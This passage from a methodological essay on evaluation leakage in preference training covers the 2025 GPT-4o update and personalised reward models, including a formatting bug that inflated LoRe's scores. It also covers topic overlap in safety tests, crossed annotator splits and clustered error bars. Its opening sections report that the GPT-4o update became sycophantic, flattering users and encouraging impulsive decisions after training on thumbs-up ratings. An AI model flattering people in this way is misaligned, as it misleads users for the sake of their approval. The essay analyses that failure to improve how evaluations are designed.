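I doubt it mattered much if some users in the A/B tests had also supplied ratings for training, though this overlap is the most obvious possible source of leakage. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the tests involved a small number of them. More importantly, flattery also appeals to people whose ratings OpenAI had never used. If the tests had included only those people, they would probably have liked the update just as much. The tests probably measured accurately whether ChatGPT's users would press thumbs-up.

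On this view, the measure was at fault. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer when they read it, not whether they later regretted an impulsive decision it encouraged. The other signals in the A/B tests have the same weakness, which may be why they didn't reveal the problem. As with the shortcuts annotators share, testing on people whose feedback wasn't used in training can't expose a liking for flattery that most people have.

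It is still arguably leakage if the claim was that the update served users better. Thumbs ratings are decent evidence for that claim as long as nobody trains on them. If an update improves the model's factual accuracy and approval rises by three points, the most likely reason is that the answers became more useful. If the same rise follows training on approval, the model may just have become more agreeable, because the training has weakened the connection between ratings and usefulness. If OpenAI had kept the ratings out of training, the A/B test would have been a more independent check.

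I find the first account more convincing, because the usual remedy for leakage, testing on new people, would not have worked. But the second explains why a measure that had worked well enough before could fail on this particular update. Both accounts are reasons to test for something that training didn't reward. OpenAI has said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over sycophancy even when A/B tests look good.

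Neither account fits neatly with OpenAI's statement that it recognised the problem within two days of the full release by monitoring early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback". Some users evidently objected. They may have described in words a problem that a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings hides, or the A/B test may have been too small to include enough of them.

### Personalised models with seen and unseen users

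A personalised reward model learns a separate set of preferences for each user, so it can benefit more than other reward models from training data on the people it will be tested with. Researchers usually report its accuracy on new comparisons from both seen users, who supplied training data, and unseen users, who didn't.

Two papers tested the same methods on PRISM, the dataset of ratings from 75 countries, and got very different results. The 2025 figures are from Bose and colleagues, who introduced LoRe, and the 2026 figures are from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. VPL and PAL are two older personalisation methods.

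| Reward model | 2025, seen | 2025, unseen | 2026, seen | 2026, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.0% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 60.4% | 59.7% |

In the earlier figures, PAL loses almost 12 points with unseen users and LoRe loses nothing. In the later ones, no method loses even one point, and LoRe's large advantage is gone. The two papers used different base models, which could explain some of the difference, but a software bug probably explains more.

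In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected answer reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A reward model could use the brackets to tell which answer was preferred. When they formatted both answers identically, accuracy on held-out data fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from. Their correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the bug affected the published accuracies.

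This is also leakage, in an extreme form, because the brackets reveal the answer and won't appear with real users' choices. Splitting by user doesn't help, since the brackets are in everyone's data. A model that had learned to spot brackets would do equally well with seen and unseen users, so LoRe's identical scores for the two groups may not reflect the excellent generalisation they seemed to show.

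After correcting the data, Eldagla and colleagues tested whether personalisation helped. They gave each user a shared set of weights plus a personal adjustment. Deleting the adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, even though the typical user in their sample had supplied 225 comparisons. For 60 unseen users, learning an adjustment from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and learning it from 50 lowered it by 0.5. The shared weights alone beat the original reward model by 2.9 points for these users.

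The method can detect personal tastes when they are strong. When simulated users had opposite preferences, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52%. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real users may have weaker preferences, or preferences in a form their method can't represent. Still, if most of what a reward model learns is common to everyone, its accuracy should drop only slightly when the users change, which would be consistent with the small gaps in the 2026 columns.

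The ordinary reward model's scores also provide a repeat of InstructGPT's labeler experiment with newer data. On PRISM, which has hundreds of users, the model did no worse with unseen people. On Reddit summaries, judged by a few dozen workers, its accuracy was 61.5% with seen workers and 60.4% with unseen ones. An untrained model did about equally well with both groups, so the unseen workers' choices weren't harder to predict. The one-point gap is within the noise of these experiments, but it is in the expected direction, since averaging over fewer people leaves more of each person's taste in the model.

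Personalisation can make predictions for new users less accurate when tastes differ a lot. The same 2026 comparison included simulated users with very diverse preferences. PReF, the method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, predicted 94.4% of choices by seen users and 81.1% by unseen ones. The ordinary reward model scored 90.3% and 90.5%. A developer who tested only on seen users would choose PReF for its four-point lead, but it would be nine points less accurate than the ordinary model for new users. The drop isn't inevitable, as the best method in that comparison scored 95.6% and 95.1%, and *CoPL* (2025) also reports similar accuracy for both groups. The PReF paper had also reported large gains for new users on other data, after fewer than ten answers from each.

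Tests on "unseen" users differ in what data the model gets first. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) gives the model 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each new user before the test, while *PerSPL* (2026) supplements a small set from each user with a shared pool of unlabelled answers. Few people would judge 300 pairs of answers before using a product. A score for new users should therefore be reported with the number of comparisons used, alongside the score at zero comparisons, because every user starts with none.

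How researchers hold out a seen user's data also matters. In PRISM, one turn of a conversation can produce several comparisons, all with the same winning answer. If some of them are in training and the rest in the test, the model can memorize which answer won, so Eldagla and colleagues hold out whole turns. Two turns of the same conversation can still be split between training and test, and they will often be about the same thing, so holding out whole conversations would be safer.

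### When to test the same users later

A personalised assistant will mostly serve users it already has data on. Testing it on new users underestimates how well it will serve these existing users, because the test removes information the assistant will have in use. The right test is on the same users at a later time, as it is in medicine for the prognosis of a known patient.

The split between training and test data must follow the order in which the data was produced. A user might spend the spring on a thesis and the autumn on job applications. A random split puts some of each in training, so the model is trained on what this person likes in a cover letter before it is tested on cover letters. In real use, the model would have only the thesis to go on when the user asked for the first cover letter. Training on the spring and testing on the autumn reproduces that situation, and also takes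 account of people changing their minds.

Later approval is also biased because dissatisfied users leave. If 600 of 1,000 users approve of a model and 200 of the others stop using it, approval rises from 60% to 75% (600 of 800) without any change in the model. The developer should keep counting everyone who was there at the start and treat departures as data. Approval can also rise simply because people get better at writing prompts with practice. Keeping a random group of users on the old version for the same period shows how much of the rise would have happened without the update.

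A later test of the same users might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, if they had tired of the flattery or come to regret the advice. But it would have taken weeks, and some people may never notice that a model agrees with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in its first post that it is revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Long-term satisfaction is a better training target than a quick thumbs-up, but once a model is trained on it, a rise in long-term satisfaction is weaker evidence that the model is serving its users well.

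## Do results on familiar topics carry over to new ones?

New users often ask about the same subjects as earlier ones, so a test with new people and new prompts can still stay within the topics of the training data. Suppose developers train a model to refuse the request "Write a fake doctor's note for my boss", then test it with "Invent hospital paperwork saying I was admitted Monday". The two prompts have no words in common, but both ask for a forged medical document. If the model refuses the second, that is good evidence that it will refuse differently worded requests for forged medical documents, but weak evidence about other kinds of harm, such as helping someone stalk a former partner.

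Searching for copied prompts or shared words can't find this link. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) introduces a small model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe before a chatbot answers them. To check whether test prompts from other datasets were new, its developers compared each one with every training prompt. They divided the number of distinct words the two prompts shared by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "the". For one pair of datasets, 93% of test prompts scored below 0.3 against the closest training prompt. That rules out most copying, but the two forgery prompts would score 0 despite their link.

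The effect on a safety score depends on how many real requests fall outside the familiar topics. Let F be the share of harmful requests the model refuses on familiar topics, N the share it refuses on new topics, and u the share of harmful requests in actual use that concern new topics. A test confined to familiar topics gives F, but the true rate is (1 − u)F + uN, so the inflation is

u × (F − N).

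If F is 98%, N is 70% and u is 20%, the inflation is 5.6 percentage points. The model then answers 7.6% of harmful requests, nearly four times the 2% measured on the test.

### Overlap "in topic but not in exact prompt"

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about this kind of overlap in *HARC*. HARC is a fine-tuning method that links a model's internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. The researchers compared it with DPO, a form of preference training, using 3,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They also tried HARC followed by DPO. They report that PKU-SafeRLHF "overlaps in topic but not in exact prompt" with their tests.

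The tests applied four known attack methods to a standard set of 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the table gives the average grade on a scale from 0 (the model declines) to 1 (it complies fully).

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.430 | 0.632 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 0.324 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.133 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 0.260 |

The best result, 0.015, comes from a model trained on the overlapping data. It supports a claim about the kinds of harm that PKU-SafeRLHF covers, in new wordings and under these attacks. A claim about harmful requests in general would need a test on other kinds of harm. Measuring how much the overlap helped would require repeating the DPO training without the shared topics and seeing how far the scores rose.

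The Qwen model did worse with HARC and DPO than with HARC alone, so overlap in topic doesn't guarantee a good score. HARC's harmful training prompts could also share topics with the test. They came from a different dataset, and Chua and colleagues report only that the test prompts are not among them.

### Were the new prompts simply harder?

A safety classifier may do well on published prompts because its developers trained it on similar ones, or because published prompts are easy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public classifiers on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts, by a reported 6.5 to 57.2 points. Young suggests that the classifiers may be overfitted to public benchmarks, or may even have been trained on the test prompts, but acknowledges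 that the experiment can't prove this.

Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A classifier that labelled everything safe would therefore be right on 38% of the published set and 7% of the new set, a drop of over 30 points.

Young also reports each classifier's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, but only for the two sets combined. If the harmless prompts were equally easy in both sets, these figures give a rough estimate for harmful prompts alone. For one classifier, the drop shrinks from 26 points to about 3, but for the classifier with the largest reported drop, it stays near 60.

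The remaining drop could still be due to difficulty, because Young wrote the new prompts to be less explicit about the harm. The corrected drops vary enormously between classifiers, but that doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause. The classifier that dropped only about 3 points had caught only about a fifth of the harmful published prompts, so its score had little room to fall.

A fairer comparison would pair each published prompt with a new one that asks for the same sort of thing just as openly. People who don't know which prompts are new could then rate how obvious the harm is in each. Including a classifier whose training data are public and contain nothing like either set would also help. If that classifier fell from 85% on the published prompts to 60% on the new ones, while another fell from 90% to 35%, difficulty could plausibly explain about 25 points of the second classifier's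 55-point drop, but the other 30 would need a different explanation.

Even this comparison would test new wording more than new topics, because a newly written prompt can concern a familiar kind of harm.

### Leaving a kind of harm out of training

Difficulty stops being a problem if the test prompts stay the same and only the training data change. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports such an experiment on WildGuardMix, a dataset that labels each unsafe prompt with one of 16 kinds of harm. The experiment removed every training prompt about four randomly chosen kinds, retrained the classifier, and compared it with the original on the same test prompts. The F1 scores here are out of 100 and penalise both misses and false alarms.

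| Kind of harm | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Three of the four scores hardly changed, which is evidence that a classifier can recognise harms it has never trained on. The average drop of about 6 points is a poor summary because copyright accounts for all of it. If every copyright test prompt is unsafe, the classifier can't raise false alarms in that category, and the F1 scores imply that the share of unsafe prompts it caught fell from about 77% to 45%.

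Copyright may be different because the requests look ordinary. A request for the full text of a novel has none of the vocabulary that violent or fraudulent requests tend to share, and is a problem only because of a rule about ownership. If this explanation is right, safety training will carry over worst to harms that don't sound harmful. This is a guess, since it is based on only four topics and a drop in one of them.

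The unchanged score for false information is weaker evidence than it seems that the classifier can handle new topics, because it had probably trained on many very similar prompts. The researchers left a related WildGuardMix category, causing material harm by spreading misinformation, in the training data. None of the other categories is that similar to copyright.

Differences in scores between categories are harder to interpret when a study doesn't vary the training data. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that the performance of safety classifiers varies substantially across kinds of harm, and suggests that developers have neglected some kinds. But categories also differ in difficulty. Even with every topic in training, the WildGuardMix classifier scored 100 on hate speech and 77.4 on social stereotypes and discrimination.

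A system may also need to recognise that a harm is new, for example so that it can send the case to a person. *ProGuard* (2025) tested this by removing a random half of the categories from several lists of harms and asking models whether unsafe content belonged to one of the remaining categories, which most models struggled to judge. A classifier can therefore block an unfamiliar kind of harm without alerting its developers that their list is incomplete.

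### Helpfulness on new topics

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) held out whole topics from preference training. Their DeepMind model helped small groups of people in Britain find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. Each person wrote an opinion, and the model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average prediction.

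The researchers sorted 2,922 questions into topics. They trained on 2,320, held out 300 from the same topics, and held out the other 302 from 14 topics not used in training. They recruited new participants for every session so that familiar participants couldn't inflate either score. In one experiment, participants rated the model's statements and opinions written by others in their group. The table shows how often they preferred the model's statements, with 95% confidence intervals.

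| Comparison | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of statements and of opinions | 78% (75–80) | 76% (74–79) |
| Highest-rated statement and highest-rated opinion | 65% (61–69) | 59.5% (56–63) |

Bakker and colleagues conclude that the model generalises "without apparent loss of performance". That is a fair reading of the first comparison. In the second, the win rate fell by 5.5 points. The intervals imply a standard error of about 2.7 points for that difference, so a modest loss is quite possible.

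New topics should make little difference here, for two reasons. The model received the participants' opinions along with the question, so it could write a statement about railways without having learned what people think about them. The questions were also similar in form, because a language model generated all of them from the same 152 examples. A model that has to supply the content itself, as in medical advice, might perform less well on new topics.

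Reward models' performance seems to drop much more when the whole dataset is unfamiliar. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, took 25 comparisons from each of four datasets that a popular reward model had trained on, and 25 from each of two it had not. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.734 on the familiar datasets and 0.377 on the unfamiliar ones.

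A different mix of prompts doesn't explain the drop. Prompts with several acceptable answers are harder to predict, but they made up 66% of the familiar sample and 68% of the unfamiliar one. The correlation also fell within each type, from 0.691 to 0.251 for prompts with several acceptable answers and from 0.835 to 0.694 for prompts with one. The drop looks smaller when measured by the average gap between the predicted and estimated shares of people, which rose only from 22 to 27 percentage points.

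Padmakumar and colleagues also had only two unfamiliar datasets, and scores on the familiar ones ranged from 0.468 for summaries to 0.974 for HH-RLHF. If some of the familiar comparisons had been in the reward model's training data, memorisation would also have widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same UltraFeedback prompts. How well the training data covered the test comparisons helped explain which models were accurate. But a Skywork reward model labeled the test comparisons, so accuracy here means agreement with that model rather than with people.

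Datasets that differ in topic usually also differ in their annotators, the annotators' instructions and the models that wrote the answers. *WorldPM* (2025) comes closer to varying topic alone, because it used votes from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites with a common format, as training data. It divided the data into computing, mathematics and everything else, found similar performance for all three, and concluded that human preferences are "domain-agnostic".

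That conclusion is too broad, since people who vote on StackExchange share customs about what makes a good answer. But it fits with the small drop in the DeepMind study, where the task and the type of participant also stayed the same. Much of the loss on unfamiliar datasets may therefore come from new standards of judgement rather than new subjects. For harmlessness, standards and subjects are harder to separate, because a new kind of harm often brings a new rule about what to refuse, as copyright does.

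### How many topics are there?

All of these results depend on how topics are divided. The simplest way is to use existing labels, such as the kinds of harm in WildGuardMix, but two labels can cover nearly the same thing, so a test topic can closely resemble a training topic. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) uses the term "topic leakage" for this. It studies programs that decide whether two pieces of fan fiction have the same author, and it treats the original story as the topic. A random split of topics could put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training set and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test set.

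To address this, they chose topics one at a time, always adding the one least similar to those already chosen. A program they had built to rely on subject words scored 0.874 with randomly chosen topics and 0.852 with dissimilar ones. The drop is small, but in the direction we would expect from leakage.

Without labels, researchers can let an algorithm find the topics. As in a search for paraphrased prompts, they turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then group the lists by k-means clustering. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until little changes. Someone has to choose k, often with the help of the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

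(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to prompts in the same cluster and b is the average distance to prompts in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that clusters are tight and well separated. *MINCE* (2026) reports scores of only 0.01 to 0.05 for three common benchmarks, even at the best k. At 0.02, a prompt is just 2% closer to its own cluster than to the next one, so the boundary between topics is largely arbitrary.

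Bakker and colleagues tried every multiple of 5 from 5 to 300 clusters and chose the number at which the silhouette score levelled off. That number is 110 in the paper's main text and 125 in its appendix. With 125 clusters, topics average about 23 questions. One cluster had 25 questions about taxes on food, and holding it out could still leave questions about other taxes in the training data. With 10 clusters, topics would average nearly 300 questions, and all questions about tax might be held out together.

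The number of clusters can change the result considerably, even with the same model and questions. Suppose the model wins 78% of comparisons on questions with a close relative in the training data and 60% on questions without one. With 125 clusters, if 90% of the held-out questions still have a close relative, the win rate on "new topics" is 76%. With 10 clusters, if only 20% do, it is 64%. The small drop that Bakker and colleagues found is therefore evidence about narrow new topics, but weak evidence about a whole new field of policy.

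When Sawatphol and colleagues raised the number of topics in the fan fiction data from 50 to 100, the average similarity between training and test topics rose from 0.766 to 0.801, even with their method of choosing dissimilar topics. The stability of the programs' ranking across test sets stayed about the same up to 90 topics, then fell at 100.

Broad topics make a stricter test, but there are fewer to hold out. Narrow topics are easier to describe, but each contains little data. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes this trade-off for 135,634 Chatbot Arena votes. With 400 clusters, the average topic has about 340 votes, and a win rate based on all of them has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 points for 20 clusters. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) holds out eight narrow topics from its 10,794 human preferences, which gives 980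 test samples, or about 120 per topic.

The model that produces the lists of numbers also matters. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, clustered Reddit posts using the internal representations of classifiers already trained to detect hate speech. F1 was about 82 out of 100 with a random split, but mostly between 0 and 25 when they held out the clusters farthest from the rest, even though the proportion of hateful posts was the same. Clusters based on the same models before hate-speech training produced an easier split.

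Poor training data doesn't seem to be the cause, because classifiers trained on these splits did about as well as others on a separate, ordinary test set. Züfle and colleagues say their splits approximate the worst case. They found no clear surface feature of the posts that explained the difficulty, so the held-out clusters may not be topics a person would recognise. As with distant test sites in ecology, a score from such a split underestimates performance on a typical new topic, but it shows how badly a classifier can fail on posts unlike those it trained on.

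## How should preference data be split for an evaluation?

A developer can't remove an annotator's influence from a model already trained on their judgements, so most of the protocol comes before training. The developer states the target population, lists the groups in the data, and holds some whole groups out of every stage of development. After training, the developer reports scores under several splits side by side.

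The running example is a developer with 10,000 comparisons, 250 from each of 40 contractors. The contractors judged answers to prompts from many customers. The developer wants to make a claim about members of the public who have never used the model.

### State the claim and list the groups

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells testers to define what they are measuring before they run anything, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. The document covers automated tests of capability, but the advice suits preference data too. "Users prefer our model" is too vague to test. "Adults in Britain who are new to the assistant will prefer its answers on whatever they ask in English" is better, because testers could in principle sample those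 people and their prompts.

*New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. The same distinction applies to annotators. For a claim about the public, the 40 contractors are only a sample, and probably an unrepresentative one.

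For each group, the developer then asks whether the model will have trained on it when people use the model for real. In the example, the answers might be these:

| Group | Will it be familiar in real use? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | No | Hold out whole annotators |
| Customers who sent prompts | No | Hold out whole customers |
| Templates | Rarely | Hold out whole templates |
| Topics | Mostly | Hold out some, and score familiar and new topics separately |
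| AI judge | No | Use an unrelated judge, and check it against people |

Some groups are nested inside others, so a split by organisation also separates users. Similarly, if annotators write their own prompts, a split by annotator also separates the prompts. Splitting is harder when groups overlap without being nested, as in the example, where each contractor judged answers for many customers and each customer's prompts went to several contractors.

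### Reserve groups before training

Next, the developer randomly selects some annotators, customers and topics for validation and others for the final test. The developer keeps data from the test groups out of initial fine-tuning, reward model training, policy training prompts, hyperparameter tuning and checkpoint selection. If the developer does use test annotators' judgments to choose a checkpoint, it needs new annotators for the final test.

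Testers often want to revise their prompts or grading criteria after seeing early answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows this, but wants them to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It is safer to base such changes on the validation groups and not use the test groups until the criteria are final.

The developer needs to reserve annotators as well as existing records, because the finished policy will write answers that nobody has judged. The reserved annotators must do no training work before they judge those answers. If the developer uses a public reward model or dataset, other annotators' judgments also enter training, usually without a record of who those annotators were. If the developer's contractors came from a large vendor, some of them may have worked on that public data. The developer can ask the vendor,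 or recruit judges elsewhere.

An outside body can also hold the test data. NIST announced in July 2026 that it would test models on datasets their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Researchers can contribute datasets, so someone could in principle submit a preference test with new annotators and new prompts. This would keep the test data out of training, though some of the annotators could still be the developer's own if nobody checked.

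### Split by two groups at once

Suppose the developer divides the 40 annotators into five folds, and divides the prompts into five folds too, keeping each customer's prompts together. If chance decided who judged what, the comparisons fill a five-by-five grid about evenly. Holding out one fold of annotators and one of prompts gives four kinds of comparison:

| | Prompts in the four training folds | Prompts in the held-out fold |
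|---|---|---|
| **Annotators in the four training folds** | 16/25 (6,400), for training | 4/25 (1,600) |
| **Annotators in the held-out fold** | 4/25 (1,600) | 1/25 (400), for the strict test |

The strict test uses only comparisons in which both the annotator and the customer are reserved. In the other two cells, which hold 32% of the comparisons, one of the two is reserved and the other appears in training, so these comparisons can't be used for training or for the strict test. A developer who pays for 10,000 comparisons therefore trains on 6,400 and discards 3,200.

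Adding topics as a third grouping makes this worse. With five folds for each grouping, 5,120 comparisons (64/125 of the data) remain for training, 80 (1/125) for the strict test, and 4,800 (60/125) are in neither. If accuracy is about 70%, a score from 80 comparisons has a standard error of 5 points, even if all the comparisons are independent. It usually makes more sense to cross the two groupings most likely to matter and test the third with a separate split.

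The discarded cells are still useful as extra tests. One has familiar annotators with new customers, and the other has new annotators with familiar customers. If the developer also sets aside a few hundred random comparisons from the training cell, the differences between the four scores show where the inflation comes from.

In *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (2012), Park and Marcotte tested seven methods for predicting whether two proteins interact. A test pair can share both of its proteins with the training data, only one, or neither. Every method's performance differed significantly across these three classes, often by a wide margin.

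| Proteins that also occur in the training data | Random test sets | All possible human protein pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Over 99% | 19.2% |
| One | Under 1% in total with the row below | 49.2% |
| Neither | – | 31.6% |

A random test set therefore measured performance on the class that makes up less than a fifth of the population. Park and Marcotte ask researchers to report each class separately, with three scores for pairs of proteins and four for pairs such as a drug and a protein, where it matters which of the two is new. Preference data needs four for the same reason. The size of the effect may differ, however, because a protein program receives a description of both proteins, whereas a reward model usually receives only the text and has to infer anything about the annotator.

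### Why not keep linked records together?

Putting any two comparisons that share a group into the same block, and then assigning whole blocks to training or test, would avoid the waste, but the blocks can grow large because the links form chains. Say Ana judged answers for customers 1 and 2, Ben for customers 2 and 3, and Carla for customers 3 and 4. Ana and Carla have no customer in common, but Ben connects them, so all three people and all four customers end up in one block.

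In real data, the chains soon connect all the annotators. MultiPref, which has four judgements per comparison, has 227 annotators. If comparisons were assigned to annotators at random, about 500 comparisons would almost certainly connect all 227 into one block, leaving no separate blocks to divide between training and evaluation. A crossed split works because it removes links between annotators by discarding the comparisons that form them.

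*Multi-level machine learning prediction of protein–protein interactions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes how to keep training and test sets from sharing proteins. For each test fold, the researchers list every protein in it, train only on pairs in which neither protein is on the list, and test on pairs in which both are. At first they kept only the pairs separate, and found that the remaining overlap in individual proteins caused a "huge bias" in the results.

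Random folds are good enough when the groups are clearly distinct. When groups resemble one another, as topics do, it is better to put similar ones on the same side of the split. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, proved that finding the best such split is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset. Their software instead looks for a good split by merging similar items into clusters and assigning whole clusters to folds. On one dataset of molecules, around 50 clusters were enough for a good result, and more than 150 brought no improvement.

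DataSAIL accepts any data for which the user can supply a measure of similarity, so it should work for annotators and topics, but it can't handle a third grouping. Joeres and colleagues also warn that if similar items tend to have the same label, the split can leave the labels badly unbalanced across folds. Splitting safety data by topic could put most of the prompts that should be refused in the test set. The software can balance the labels if the user asks.

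### Compare the splits to find the link that matters

Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026), in *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, show what comparing several splits can reveal. They retrained four published models under each split to predict whether an enzyme, a kind of protein, acts on a given small molecule. The table gives the results for the two strongest models as AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a true pair above a false one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

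| Split | FusionESP | ProSmith |
|---|---|---|
| Original split, which separates very similar proteins | 0.955 | 0.954 |
| Similar proteins separated more thoroughly | 0.912 | 0.889 |
| New molecules | 0.724 | 0.792 |
| New molecules, with similar ones kept together | 0.550 | 0.555 |
| Both proteins and molecules separated by similarity | 0.543 | 0.530 |
| Original method, on only the data that the two-way split keeps | 0.944 | 0.892 |

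The original split was by protein, but shared proteins turned out to be a smaller source of leakage than shared molecules. The models did fairly well on unfamiliar proteins but were close to guessing on unfamiliar molecules. Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues point out that the dataset has 12,010 proteins and only 1,354 small molecules, so the same molecule occurs with many proteins and connects the training data to the test data. Preference data is often just as lopsided, with a few dozen annotators and thousands of prompts. Shared annotators may therefore be a source of leakage too, though the scores would have to confirm it, because a reward model isn't given the annotator's identity.

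The last row is a control that preference researchers should copy. A two-way split discards data, and training on less data may by itself make a model do worse. ProSmith lost 0.062 when the researchers applied the original method to the smaller dataset, so they can't attribute that part of its fall to unfamiliar proteins and molecules. In the running example, the developer should also train a reward model on 6,400 comparisons chosen at random and compare its result with the result from the crossed split.

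### How much evidence do 40 annotators provide?

As the bound from Barreto and colleagues implied, 10,000 comparisons from 40 people contain much less information about the public than one comparison each from 10,000 people. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, a formula by Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, applies to model evaluation:

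design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of comparisons per annotator, and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two comparisons by the same person. With m = 250 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.05 = 13.45, so 10,000 comparisons give only as much information as about 10,000 / 13.45 = 743 independent ones. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.7 points instead of the 0.46 given by the usual formula for independent comparisons.

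At 70% accuracy, a ρ of 0.05 means that the model's accuracy varies between annotators with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the standard deviation were 5 points, ρ would be about 0.012 and the data would be equivalent to about 2,500 independent comparisons. Developers should therefore estimate ρ from their own data. The next table still uses 0.05.

| Annotators | Comparisons each | Total | Worth in independent comparisons |
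|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 743 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 100,000 | 794 |
| 80 | 125 | 10,000 | 1,389 |
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 4,545 |
| 8 | 250 | 2,000 | 149 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 116 |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same 40 annotators barely increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed 40/ρ, or 800. Having twice as many annotators each judge half as many comparisons nearly doubles it. The last two rows show a held-out fold of eight annotators and the strict test from the crossed split. The strict test has a fifth as many comparisons as the fold, but its effective sample size is more than three quarters as large when only correlation within annotators is taken into account.

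Other groupings reduce the value further. For annotators and topics that cut across each other evenly, the number of independent comparisons N is approximately given by

1/N = ρ_A/A + ρ_T/T + (1 − ρ_A − ρ_T)/n

where A is the number of annotators, T the number of topics and n the number of comparisons. If there are only 20 topics, even a ρ_T of 0.02 reduces the 743 to about 427.

### Error bars for grouped data

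Nobody needs to guess ρ to get an honest error bar. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists have used for a long time:

SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s_i is 1 if the model got comparison i right and 0 if not, and s̄ is the average. The sum covers every pair of different comparisons from the same group, counted in both orders. If the model does unusually well or badly on everything one person judged, most of that person's products are positive and the standard error grows. If results within a group are unrelated, the products cancel, leaving SE₀.

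Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both errors for the company's models on three benchmarks whose questions come in groups. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times the ordinary one. The groups in these benchmarks are passages and questions, but the formula works the same way for annotators.

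The choice of standard error can decide whether a model passes. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) notes that people increasingly use such scores to decide whether a model meets a required standard. Suppose the standard is 70% and the reward model scores 72%. With the ordinary standard error of 0.46 points, it passes by more than four standard errors. With the clustered standard error of 1.7 points, it passes by just over one, and it might well have failed with a different 40 annotators.

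Testing two models on the same comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because an annotator who is hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models' results on each comparison, then clustering the differences. If each model's score has an error of 1.7 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has an error of about 1.1 points, compared with 2.4 for two unrelated tests.

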